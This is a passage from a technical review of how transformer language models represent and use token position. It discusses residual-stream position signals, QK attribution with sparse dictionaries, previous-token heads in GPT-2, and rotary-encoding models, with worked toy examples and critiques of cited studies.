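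The explanations for differences between models are even weaker. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that Mistral accumulates position information from layer to layer because of its sliding window, which limits how far back a token can attend. But the original Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096 tokens, so it excludes nothing from a text of 256 tokens. Ruscio and colleagues attribute Qwen's low share to its modified rotation frequencies. Qwen also lacks a BOS token, so it has no constant vector at the start of every text, which could lower the share just as well.

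Removing the rotation increased leakage by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2. Ruscio and colleagues take this as a sign that rotation normally obscures position information in the stream. The increase could also come from the measure, which is a share of variance. If relative offsets accounted for half of the variance in a head's scores, removing their effect would double the share of everything else, including absolute position.

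They found a similar increase after shuffling the rotation frequencies among dimensions, and they describe the shuffle as destroying the relative property. But the algebra of rotary encoding holds for any set of frequencies, so if queries and keys receive the same shuffle, their product still depends on position only through the offset. The increase may only reflect the effect of disrupting a trained model.

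Under the causal mask, the vector at position 0 depends only on the token there. Ruscio and colleagues confirm that with BOS in place, this vector is identical across texts at every layer they checked and about 14 times as long as typical vectors at later positions. Later heads can read this constant vector. To measure its contribution, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS embedding with a random token's, which reduced the leakage at positions 0 to 4 of Llama-3.2-3B by about 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068.

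They ran this test with the mask already removed, so position 0 could attend to the whole text and its vector no longer depended on the first token alone. Random tokens also suppress the sink, so the 40% may mostly measure how much of the early leakage was due to the sink. A more thorough replacement, which overwrote the vector at position 0 in every layer with an average from the middle of the same text, instead raised leakage by 28%. They attribute this rise to the variation between texts that the replacement introduces.

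Ruscio and colleagues also tried to locate the signal, but their results need careful interpretation. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the stream direction that best predicts position reduced leakage by 3%. Zeroing the 52 heads that attend most to the sink reduced it by 8%, while zeroing 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. They conclude that the signal is spread over many directions and heads.

The comparison between the two sets of heads is fair, and it suggests that the sink-reading heads have no special role. Comparing the direction with the random heads is less fair, because removing one direction out of 2,048 is a much smaller intervention than silencing a tenth of all heads. A random direction would have been a better control. Later layers could also write position again after the removal. The 3% still rules out this one direction being responsible for most of the leakage. If the signal occupies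 about nine dimensions, as in Llama 2, removing the best one would leave the other eight in place.

### A bias toward early tokens, or a position code?

Even if the mask leaves traces of position in the stream, a model might be unable to use them as an index. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue that the mask only biases attention toward early tokens. They track how much each input token contributes to each output after several attention layers, counting indirect routes. The first token can reach every later token both directly and through all the tokens in between, and each layer adds more routes. They prove that without a position encoding, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. For any later token j, the share after t layers is at most

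C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The proof assumes bounded weights and a network made only of attention layers with a single head. It leaves out the MLPs and the residual stream, so each layer replaces the previous vectors instead of adding to them.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether training can turn the mask into a position code. A two-layer network saw eight labelled items, followed by a query that matched either the first or the last item, and had to give the matching label. If the network could encode any position, it should have learned to favour both ends. It did so with rotary or sinusoidal encoding, but with a causal mask and no encoding it learned to favour only the first position. They take this as evidence against Kazemnejad and colleagues' idea that the mask can stand in for a position encoding.

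The experiment shows that models do not automatically learn a useful position code. This is consistent with the results of Gu and colleagues, whose model without position encoding failed to learn to classify distances. Larger models might still learn such a code. The construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues requires an MLP between the attention layers, which Wu and colleagues' network lacked because its only MLP was at the end. The models that Haviv and colleagues trained had MLPs throughout, and probes recovered position from them well beyond the first token.

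We also can't infer anything about the rotary network's stream from its success, since it may have favoured the last item only because rotary attention can give more weight to small offsets. The effect of channel 213 on Mistral's attention is more relevant to large rotary models, but a bias is enough to explain that too. A quantity that rises slowly along the text can make a model favour early or late passages without being precise enough to distinguish position 500 from position 501.

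### What a dictionary could find

The averages, and the channels that persist in random strings, are good evidence that the residual stream of trained rotary models contains absolute position. The signal is strongest near the start, though some of that strength comes from the first token. It continues for at least a thousand tokens, but neighbouring positions differ less further on. It probably occupies several directions, perhaps about nine, far fewer than the number of channels it affects.

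A dictionary trained on such a stream would most easily learn features for the first few tokens and broad features that strengthen or weaken along the text. The context-position features in Gemma Scope match the broad kind. The dictionary would be less likely to learn narrow features for later positions, like those at GPT-2's input, because neighbouring positions differ too little.

A dictionary may also miss much of the positional signal. By Song and Zhong's ratios, ignoring Llama 2's strongest positional direction would add at most about four percentage points to the unexplained variance, and probably far less. Representing that direction may not reduce the error enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty, so training could well leave the component in the reconstruction error.

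In Qwen models the first token differs from text to text, and so does the signal that later heads read from it. Ruscio and colleagues found that the identity of the first token predicted 91% of the variance in the main output direction of one sink-reading head in layer 5. Because the output of such a head varies with the first token, a dictionary would be more likely to represent it with features for particular tokens than with a feature for position.

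Averaging can also show how much of the signal a given dictionary captures. Each stream vector equals the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error, so the same is true of the averages at each position:

p_t = b_d + Σ_n f̄_n(t) d_n + ē(t)

Here f̄_n(t) is the average activation of feature n at position t, and ē(t) is the average error there. The equation holds exactly, whatever the features mean. If ē(t) varies strongly with t, the dictionary has missed part of the positional signal. If many f̄_n(t) vary a little, ordinary features carry position collectively, and a search for individual position features would miss it. Running this calculation on random strings with the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, whose training suppressed dense features, would show whether the position signal ended up in the features or in the error.

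## Explaining position-driven attention with learned embeddings

Even in GPT-2, it is hard to use the labels of position features to explain why a head attends one token back. Position features should be most useful for explaining attention in this model, because its position signal is strong and, at the input to the first layer, appears in features that are easy to label.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

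Take a sparse autoencoder trained on the stream that a head reads, and write the vectors at query position i and key position j as

x_i = b_d + Σ_m f_m(x_i) d_m + ε_i

x_j = b_d + Σ_n f_n(x_j) d_n + ε_j

where ε is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. With M = W_Q^T W_K as before, the score becomes

s_ij = x_i^T M x_j = Σ_m Σ_n f_m(x_i) f_n(x_j) · d_m^T M d_n + terms that contain b_d or ε

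Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. If 50 features are active on each side, multiplying out gives 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms, of which 2,500 pair one feature with another. The terms add up to the score exactly. One then sorts them by size and reads the labels of the largest. If a model normalises the stream before computing queries and keys, as GPT-2 does, Kamath and colleagues first replace the normalisation with a linear approximation.

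He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already split scores this way in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did the same with dictionaries for the keys and queries themselves, and also examined the difference between the scores of two key positions. The softmax depends only on these differences, since A_ij / A_ik = exp(s_ij − s_ik), so even a large term has no effect on where the head attends if it is the same for every key. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their lists explain scores but not the competition between them, and that they still have to look for important competitors by hand.

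In GPT-2's first layer, positional causes appear in this list as ordinary feature pairs. Token and position features are almost completely separate in that layer, so the position-position part of the score is a sum over pairs with labels such as "around position 5" and "around position 4". An attribution graph with frozen attention leaves these pairs out. It can include position features that the head copies along with its values, but it cannot show that they directed the head's attention.

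Kamath and colleagues also show how to test an entry in the list. In the Aunt Sally example, they removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the "Sally" token, but only when computing the attention scores of a chosen set of heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. The same intervention on GPT-2's position features would show which heads depend on them, but none of the work discussed here includes it.

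### A toy case with eight positions

Suppose a text has eight tokens, at positions 0 to 7, and a head gives the previous token a score of c and every other token a score of 0. Suppose also that the dictionary has one feature per position, each with an activation of 1, and no error. For a query at position 5 and a key at position 4, the list contains a single non-zero term, "position 5 with position 4", which fully and correctly accounts for the score. But describing the rule "attend one back" takes seven such pairs, or 1,023 in a context of 1,024 tokens. The list doesn't connect these pairs, so a reader has to notice that the two positions always differ by one.

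Now give the dictionary one on-off feature for every two positions: 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7. The best direction for each feature is the average of its two position vectors, which leaves half of their difference as error. For a query at 4, the score splits as follows:

| Term | Key at 3 | Key at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature with key feature | c/4 | c/4 |
| Query error with key feature | c/4 | c/4 |
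| Query feature with key error | c/4 | −c/4 |
| Query error with key error | c/4 | −c/4 |
| Total | c | 0 |

The feature pair contributes equally to both keys, so it cannot explain why the head attends more to position 3 than to position 2. That difference comes entirely from the terms with a key error. If c = 5, the head gives 97% of its attention to the token at position 3, but scores built from the feature pairs alone would give that token 28%, the same as the tokens at positions 2 and 4.

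The coarser dictionary does not shorten the list of pairs. An odd position's predecessor is in the same block and an even position's is in the previous block, so the rule still requires seven pairs, or 1,023 in the longer context.

Graded activations restore some of the precision. The position features that Chughtai and Lau found overlap and vary smoothly in strength. If the feature for 2–3 has an activation of 1 at position 3 and 0.8 at position 2, a feature pair that contributes 5 to the score for the key at position 3 contributes 4 at position 2. The head's attention to position 3 is then 2.7 times its attention to position 2, compared with a true ratio of 148.

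Neighbouring positions on GPT-2's actual helix are more alike than this. Even where a feature's sine wave is steepest, its value changes by only about 1.2% of the wave's amplitude per token. A contribution that peaks at 5 would therefore differ by at most about 0.06 between neighbours, which would give one about 6% more attention than the other. To attend exactly one token back, a head needs far larger positional terms or another source of information.

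### How GPT-2's previous-token heads work

The researcher who found the helix reported in a later forum post that in 69 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the previous token receives more attention on average than the token at any other offset. Most of these heads also attend a good deal to other offsets. In head 2.2 (layer 2, head 2, both counted from 0), the second most attended offset gets about a third as much attention as the first, while in head 4.11 it gets 1%.

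The researcher tested whether such heads look up the position embedding of the preceding token, as one would expect. The test averaged the embeddings in groups of ten, so that ten tokens in a row received identical position vectors. The attention patterns of heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 hardly changed, and GPT-2 could still repeat a two-word string in the right order. Performance began to fail only with groups of 50 to 100.

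The missing precision comes from earlier attention layers. When the researcher fed GPT-2 a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average vector, the residual stream at layer 2 contained a new helix. It lay in nearly the same three dimensions as the original but followed a different curve. Averaging the new helix over groups of ten positions just before head 2.2 badly damaged that head's attention pattern.

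The post's explanation of head 2.2 can be written as an approximate score for tokens close to the query:

s_ij ≈ g(j − i) − c · match(i, j)

The first term rises along the text, so by itself it would favour tokens after the query, but the causal mask excludes those. The second term, where match is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, lowers the score of the current token. If c is greater than g, the previous token scores highest. The head therefore needs only the direction in which the text runs, not a single point on the helix, which would be hard to separate from neighbouring positions.

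If this account is right, the head should also fail when a token occurs twice in a row, because the match term then lowers the preceding token's score as well. The post reports similar trouble with repeated tokens, though for head 4.11. The account holds only near the query, because on a circle with a period of 512 positions, a score that rises at the query peaks three quarters of a turn back, about 384 tokens earlier. To work in long texts, the head must also use something else, perhaps the rise of the helix along its axis.

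The QK attribution list for the pair (i, i − 1) is therefore not enough. It would contain broad position features and a fairly unremarkable total. The match term appears only in the current token's list, as a negative entry, and the mask appears in no list because it is not part of the product. Differences between lists are more informative. Comparing the preceding token's list with that of the token before it gives g, and comparing the preceding token's list with the current token's gives c − g.

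Head 4.11 works differently. Its score peaks distinctly one token back, and averaging the positional helix just before this head had little effect. The researcher concludes that the head combines signals from at least six earlier, less precise heads. Its feature list would therefore probably contain features about neighbouring words, with position features further upstream. GPT-2 does use the head's output. In a text that repeated "ninja turtle pirate", the researcher redirected the head's attention and doubled its output to the stream. The probability of "turtle" after "ninja" fell from 99% to 26%, and that of "pirate" rose to 65%. Without the doubling, these probabilities changed little, so other heads probably supply the same information.

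### One curve instead of a thousand pairs

The first layer is an exception, because no earlier attention layer can help its heads. A follow-up check found that averaging the embeddings made a large difference to heads 0.4 and 0.7, though not to most of the others. A separate forum analysis from 2025 explains what is special about these two. It splits each key into a part P_j that depends only on position and a remainder E_j that depends on the text:

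exp(q_i · k_j) = exp(q_i · P_j) × exp(q_i · E_j)

Normalising the first factor over the visible tokens gives what the analysis calls a positional kernel:

K_i(j) = exp(q_i · P_j) / Σ_{m≤i} exp(q_i · P_m)

In the first layer, this is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same. For later layers, one can estimate P_j by averaging the keys at position j over about 500 texts. Up to normalisation, this average is the positional vector multiplied by W_K.

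The kernels in GPT-2 small typically fall off within a few tokens, decay slowly or stay almost flat. In the first layer, heads 3, 4 and 7 have short kernels that fall off within a few tokens, which is consistent with the damage that averaging did to heads 4 and 7. A head's kernel changes little from one query to another, and the short kernels shift with the query's position. A single curve over relative offsets can then replace the 1,023 pairs of the toy case.

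A kernel's width is defined as 1 / Σ_j K_i(j)², which equals m for a kernel spread evenly over m tokens. Short kernels are common in layers 2 to 4, where the previous-token heads are. Layer 5 contains induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Their kernels are nearly flat, as expected, since the earlier occurrence can be at any distance.

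Kernels can also distinguish heads that seem to do the same job. Earlier work identified 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 as heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The kernels of these heads show that 0.1 and 0.10 favour nearby copies, while 0.5 treats all distances about equally. A list of token-feature pairs for a single prompt would not show this difference.

In later layers, the method's assumption of a fixed positional part is only an approximation. Many heads there also attend to the first token when their usual function does not apply, so the analysis excludes the first few positions. A kernel also omits anything that depends on the match between query and key. For head 2.2, the kernel should peak at the current token, because the method treats the term that lowers that token's score as content.

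### A dictionary trained on attention patterns

Ordinary dictionaries reconstruct everything in the stream, including much that a given layer's attention ignores. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) instead trained dictionaries to reproduce attention patterns in layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. For each layer, one encoder-decoder takes the normalised stream as input and predicts the queries of all 12 heads, and a second predicts the keys. The main loss measures how far the attention pattern computed from the predicted queries and keys is from the true pattern, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Two auxiliary losses each use predictions for only the queries or only the keys, with true values for the other, and a penalty keeps the activations sparse.

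A second stage identifies the feature pairs that matter. With 2,400 query features, 2,400 key features and 12 heads, there are about 69 million possible combinations. Multiplying the decoder vectors gives each combination a weight, but a large weight may be irrelevant if the two features never occur together. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore trained a mask over the weights, with a penalty on every combination it kept. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the combinations, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer, and the patterns remained accurate.

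| Features still live after training | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the query side | 144 | 157 | 270 |
| On the key side | 524 | 256 | 466 |

The rest of the features died in training, meaning they were never active. These dead features account for much of the reduction in pairs, but the mask also removed 80% to 90% of the combinations of live features. Only 14 to 20 features were active at a time on each side. When Wynroe and Sharkey reconstructed the queries and keys directly, they needed about 16,000 features to get patterns of similar quality. They take this as evidence that much of the variation in queries and keys does not affect attention, though they caution that their dictionaries were probably not optimally trained and that many features were hard to interpret.

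Some pairs of query and key features are easy to interpret. In layer 10, for example, a query feature for months pairs with a key feature for numbers that could complete a date. Another query feature, active on a large share of tokens, was puzzling until its partners were examined. One of the strongest partners is a key feature active only on the BOS token. The query feature seems to make several heads attend to BOS, which in effect switches them off.

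They report no features for position. Yet the layer 2 dictionary has to reproduce head 2.2, whose attention depends on position. The dictionary has 144 live query features, so it cannot have one for each of 1,024 positions. It must use features that each cover a range of positions, mix position into other features, or reproduce this head less accurately.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training (2025)* reduces the work differently, by training GPT-2 further until most of its attention weights are exactly zero. Covering 90% of the influence between features then requires 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. Each key-query pair is a pair of token positions, so there are fewer scores to explain, but each remaining score still splits into as many feature pairs as before.

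### Mixing position with meaning

A reader of Wynroe and Sharkey's post asked how their dictionaries represented position. The reader worried that they would learn "semi-local codes", features that respond to a certain kind of content in a certain stretch of the text. Position would then be spread over many pairs whose labels mention mostly meaning. As a test, the reader proposed computing how much of each feature's variance position explains:

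R_n = Var_t(average of f_n at position t) / Var(f_n)

If every feature came out near 0% or near 100%, the dictionary would have separated the two.

Chughtai and Lau found a near-separation at the input to GPT-2's first layer, which suggests that position features there score well above the rest on this measure. The result would probably be less clear deeper in the network. For example, suppose the early feature that Dorrell found in layer 8 is binary, active on 20% of the first 40 tokens in a 128-token context and never afterwards. Position explains about 15% of its variance, so the test would correctly flag it as mixed.

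However, the score can miss position dependence in rare features. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens in the first half of the context and on none in the second scores 0.5%, although it never responds to the same content late in the text. A low score is therefore weak evidence that position doesn't affect a feature. Moving the same passage to different positions and comparing the activations would be a better check.

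The reader also suggested handling position separately even if the dictionary isolates it well, because converting it into features probably makes it harder to interpret. The toy case supports this. In GPT-2, one could subtract the average vector m_i at each position and train the dictionary on the remainder. Expanding the attention score as in the first layer then gives a position-position term, m_i^T M m_j, that is exact at every position and needs no features. If this term depends mainly on the offset, one can plot it as a single curve. Only the remainders need features, though they can still mix position and meaning, because subtracting an average removes only what is constant across texts.

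A second reader replied that circuits might use relative rather than absolute position. This reader proposed running the model twice with different random position offsets, training the dictionary on one run to predict the keys and queries of the other, and then adding relative position back. Wynroe and Sharkey answered questions in the discussion about their losses and dictionary sizes, but did not respond to this proposal.

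If the two parts of such a split overlap, it is unclear which should get credit for what they share. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances (2026)* projects a head's query vectors first onto a subspace for an item's place in an order and then onto one for the item's wording, and measures how much of the score neither explains. When the subspaces overlap, the first gets credit for the shared part. Likewise, an analysis that subtracts position first would count anything that usually goes along with position, such as the style of opening sentences, as positional.

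### A position signal that depended on "and"

A well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small shows that a positional label can mislead. In the indirect-object task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Near the end of the circuit, name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. Other heads change the name-mover heads' queries so that they attend less to "John".

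Wang and colleagues found that these changes carry two signals. One identifies the repeated name. The other, which they called the position signal, steers the name movers away from the place where "John" first appeared, whatever name is there. The position signal has the larger effect, and it comes from heads that detect the repetition. When the researchers replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, performance dropped at least 88% as much as when they altered the later heads directly. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

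This shows that the circuit depends on something about the first "John" other than the name itself. But in a sentence with two names joined by "and", moving "John" from second place to first changes its absolute position, its distance from the second "John", its order among the names and its side of the "and" all at once. Wang and colleagues wrote that they had not investigated how the signal worked and had not yet checked whether the heads copied information from the position embeddings.

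Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied the question in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, using dictionaries trained on the combined output of a layer's heads. They removed layer 5's features one at a time and found three that clearly mattered to the task. All three are active on repeated names, but they differ in whether the name's earlier occurrence came before or after "and".

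They then tested this idea without the dictionary, by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. In one set, they changed all the names and added filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. This changed absolute positions and distances but kept the name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, on a scale where deleting the outputs gives 0%. In the other set, they only changed "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%.

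The first result rules out absolute position and distance as the main content of the signal. The second rules out order alone, since "alongside" leaves the names in the same order. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal depends solely on the name's place relative to "and", but the remaining 43% makes "solely" too strong. Order may also contribute, or "alongside" may partly activate the same features. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also analysed this task with dictionaries in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Kissane and colleagues note that this analysis also found features related to "and".

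Wang and colleagues' description of the heads suggests a simple mechanism for part of this. The induction heads attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first one. In "John and Mary", that token is "and", so these heads can pick up "and" directly. In "Mary and John went", it is "went". This mechanism still depends on position, because induction heads rely on previous-token heads to mark which word each token follows. But position is used several layers before the name movers, which receive information about a neighbouring word.

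QK attribution gives a similar result for the name movers. In a forum write-up of the work, the same researchers expanded part of one name mover's attention score into feature pairs, with layer 5 features on the query side and stream features on the key side. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance over 100 prompts, while all the terms involving dictionary error explained about 15%. The query features concern whether a repeated name first appeared before or after "and", and the key features mark a name that follows "and". The pairs raised attention to the name after "and" when the repeated name had come first, and lowered that attention when the repeated name had come second. None of the eight pairs involves a feature for absolute position.

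The dictionaries could not cover the whole circuit. Performance on the task dropped noticeably when the researchers used reconstructions from the dictionaries for layers 7 and 8, which contain the heads that pass the signal on. But the finding about "and" also rests on the altered sentences, which do not depend on a dictionary. Even in a model with position embeddings in its stream, researchers have to vary the words' positions and their neighbours separately before calling a cause positional.

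## Explaining position-driven attention in rotary models

In a rotary model's first layer, the rotation changes the size of every term in the attention score. The layer has none of the positional feature pairs that appear in GPT-2's first layer, and a list of terms does not show the rotation's effect unless someone calculates it.

### Feature pairs whose effect depends on the offset

Write δ for the relative offset i − j. With the rotation between the query and key matrices, and both stream vectors written as sums of dictionary features, the score becomes

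s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n f_m(x_i) f_n(x_j) · g_mn(δ) + terms that contain b_d or ε

g_mn(δ) = d_m^T W_Q^T R(−δ) W_K d_n

This is QK attribution with one change. The weight that connects query feature m to key feature n used to be a fixed number, and it is now a function of the offset. Because the rotation turns each pair of dimensions separately, the function is a sum of waves:

g_mn(δ) = Σ_r A_r cos(θ_r δ − φ_r)

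Here A_r is the product of the two features' lengths in rotary pair r, after multiplication by W_Q and W_K, and φ_r is the angle from the query part to the key part. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 rotary pairs, each with its own A_r and φ_r, so 128 numbers describe how two features interact at every offset. The rule "attend one back" took 1,023 feature pairs in the toy case for GPT-2, but a single curve can express it in a rotary model, and that curve is exact at every position.

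The terms with the dictionary's constant vector b_d also change. In GPT-2, the product of the query's constant part and the key's constant part is the same for every key, apart from the effects of normalisation, so it cancels in the softmax. In a rotary model, this product is b_d^T W_Q^T R(−δ) W_K b_d, which varies with the key's offset δ. A head can therefore give more attention to some offsets than others even when no feature is active at either token. Qwen2.5 models also add trained constants to the queries and keys before the rotation, which can have the same effect.

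In their footnote on rotary encoding, Kamath and colleagues say that the basic idea of QK attribution extends to all the common attention designs they know of. The formulas above support this, but they also change how to read a list of contributions. In the Aunt Sally example, they write that they have "ignored the effect of positional information". In a rotary model, the lists for two titles could contain the same two features with the same activations and still show different contributions, entirely because of the curve.

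Constant terms already matter in Kamath and colleagues' case studies. When Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Aunt Mary Sue", some of the heads involved have a sizeable term that pairs the constant part of the query with name features on the key side. Kamath and colleagues interpret this as a general tendency to attend to names. If the model were rotary, this term would have an offset curve too, and the tendency might be to attend to nearby names.

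### A previous-token head with no active features

Suppose that the constant parts of a head's query and key use only two rotary pairs. One turns by 1 radian per token and the other by 0.1. In both, the product of the lengths is 10, and the key part is ahead of the query part by exactly the angle that the pair turns in one token. The score is then

s(δ) = 10 cos(δ − 1) + 10 cos(0.1(δ − 1))

| Offset | Fast pair | Slow pair | Score |
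|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 5.4 | 9.95 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 9.95 | 15.4 |
| 4 | −9.9 | 9.6 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 17.9 |
| 64 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 19.9 |

For a query at position 30, this head gives 87% of its attention to the previous token and 10% to the token seven back. With only the slow pair turning, the previous token gets 18%, hardly more than its neighbours. With only the fast pair turning, it gets 23%, and the tokens 20 and 26 places back get almost as much, because the fast pair completes a turn about every six tokens. In a longer text, even the two pairs together fail to single out the previous token, since both have nearly returned to their starting angles at offset 64. Adding a third pair that turned by 0.01 radians per token, with the same amplitude, would make the attention score at offset 64 about two points lower than at offset 1.

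QK attribution for the previous token would contain a single entry, a constant-with-constant term of 20 labelled "bias". For the token seven back, it would contain the same entry with a value of 17.9. A reader could tell from the two lists that the bias favours the previous token, but not why.

To see how much of the entry depends on the offset, one can hold both stream vectors fixed and recalculate it at other offsets. This takes no further runs of the model, because only R changes. Over the 31 offsets visible from position 30, the entry averages 1.1, so 18.9 of the 20 points depend on the offset. The same calculation works for any entry. A pair of word features contributes because of the words if its entry is nearly flat across offsets, and because the words are the right distance apart if its entry peaks sharply. The average depends on the range of offsets included, so the whole curve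 is more informative than a single split into position and content.

### Previous-token heads in trained models

Trained rotary models contain heads much like this one. Cheng and colleagues searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for heads that give at least 10% of their attention, on average, to one fixed offset. They used 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each and excluded the first four positions because of attention sinks. All three models have such heads for offsets below five.

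When the researchers replaced the texts with random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their average attention to the preferred offset, and that attention often increased. Random tokens have no grammar or topic, so the heads cannot be relying on either.

Cheng and colleagues then measured how much the queries and keys differ between tokens before the rotation. They computed the share of total squared length that lies along a single direction, which would be 1 if all the vectors were parallel. In each model, the average share for these heads is above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and it is lower for heads in general. The stream vectors that the heads read vary far more. In the first layer of the Gemma and Llama models, the token embeddings share a direction, which W_Q and W_K pick out. For Qwen2.5, they attribute the similarity to large trained constants in the queries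 and keys.

A dictionary would probably represent most of such a common direction in b_d or in features active on nearly every token. Feature lists for these heads would then look like the toy example, with one large entry that has no useful label.

The paper's conclusion that the rotation drives almost all the variation in these heads' scores is a little too strong. With a share of 0.9, the part of a vector that varies between tokens is still about a third as long as the common part. If the common part contributes 20 points to a score, the rest could shift it by several points. The paper also requires only that either the queries or the keys be nearly parallel, and a head with constant queries and varied keys can still choose between tokens by their content.

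To find out which rotary pairs matter, the researchers divided the 64 pairs in each head into fast, medium and slow groups, then left six pairs in one group unrotated at a time. Attention to the preferred offset fell most for fast pairs, mildly for medium pairs and least for slow ones. The toy head behaves similarly at short range, since it needs the fast pair to distinguish neighbouring tokens.

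With a much lower threshold, Cheng and colleagues also find heads that prefer offsets above 1,000. On average, those heads give only about 0.1% of their attention to the preferred offset, compared with about 0.04% under uniform attention. Many other influences could outweigh such a weak preference.

### Telling position from content

The idea that heads use different rotary frequencies for different purposes goes back to work on Gemma 7B by Barbero and colleagues (2024). *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) summarises their findings. Heads that attend to fixed offsets rely on pairs of dimensions that rotate quickly. Heads that match meanings rely on slow pairs, which turn so little over short distances that they hardly disturb the match. Because even the slow pairs turn a long way over a long text, Barbero and colleagues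 tried keeping only the fastest 75% of the frequencies, and performance improved.

Urrutia and colleagues define the two behaviours by fixing a query and rearranging the vectors of the earlier tokens. The head acts positionally on that input if the scores stay at the same places, and symbolically if each score moves with its vector. They prove that a head can do both only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score.

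The test for real models is simpler. The prompt contains 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. The test compares the average attention the last token gives to each block of the prompt before and after two blocks are swapped. Suppose the averages for those two blocks are 0.4 and 0.1 before the swap. If they stay the same, attention stayed with the position and the positional score is 1. If they become 0.1 and 0.4, attention moved with the content and the symbolic score is 1. The scores are cosine similarities, so in either case the other score is 0.47 rather than 0. If a head attends almost equally to both blocks, both scores are close to 1.

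In Gemma 2 2B, heads in early layers are mostly positional and heads in late layers mostly symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues also score each rotary pair separately. Fairly fast pairs look positional and slow pairs look symbolic. The fastest pairs score high on both, which the paper interprets as uniform attention.

Averaging over blocks may explain why this last result seems to conflict with the importance of fast pairs in previous-token heads. The fastest pair completes one turn in about as many tokens as a statement contains. If each block holds one statement, the pair's peaks and troughs average out within the block, and all blocks look alike. Such a test cannot distinguish an offset of one from an offset of two, so it is poorly suited to finding previous-token heads and better suited to finding heads that attend more to a broad region of the text.

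Kamath and colleagues left open the question of how a head picks the most recent of several matching tokens. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a single head with two rotary pairs can do this. One pair matches content and does not turn, while the other turns slowly and favours nearby tokens. If the slow pair turns by 0.03 radians per token and has an amplitude of 10, a match one token back scores 1.7 points more than an identical match twenty tokens back and gets 5.7 times as much attention. In experiments, small one-head models could not learn the task with a single pair but could with two, as long as the turning pair was slow enough.

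Under the formal definition, a head without rotary encoding is symbolic on every input, since its scores depend only on the vectors. GPT-2's previous-token heads would therefore count as symbolic, even though the vectors they read contain position information. Rearranging vectors differs from rearranging words because, after a word swap, the model writes new position information into the stream at each place, and a head that reads it keeps attending to the same place.

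### Moving the rotation into the token vectors

Another approach keeps the query-key matrix fixed and changes the vectors on either side of it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues take this approach in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which presents ACC++, a dictionary-free method for tracing why a head attends to a particular token. ACC++ splits each stream vector into the outputs of the earlier layers' heads and MLPs. It also splits the matrix W_Q^T W_K into pairs of singular directions, one for the query side and one for the key side, and each direction interacts only with its partner. A candidate signal is the part of one component's output that lies along one of these directions. ACC++ estimates how much each candidate affects the attention weight, then removes the strongest until the weight falls below a threshold.

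Rotary encoding complicates this because the matrix becomes W_Q^T R(−δ) W_K, which has different singular directions at every offset. An earlier version of the method worked with a separate matrix for each offset. ACC++ instead defines

x̃_i = W_Q^+ R(i) W_Q x_i and x̃_j = W_K^+ R(j) W_K x_j

where W_Q^+ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q, a matrix chosen so that W_Q W_Q^+ is the identity. The score is then

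s_ij = x̃_i^T W_Q^T W_K x̃_j

A model normally projects a stream vector to a query or key and then rotates it. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a short web post about the derivation, describes the reverse order, rotating first and then projecting. The result is the same if no row of W_Q or W_K is a linear combination of the other rows in its matrix. Franco and colleagues checked that the matrices in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B are far enough from such dependence for reliable calculation.

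The method produces much smaller circuits than its predecessor. For the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 and 215. Franco and colleagues credit the reduction to more precise candidates and to measuring effects after the softmax, not to the treatment of rotation, which mainly simplifies the calculation.

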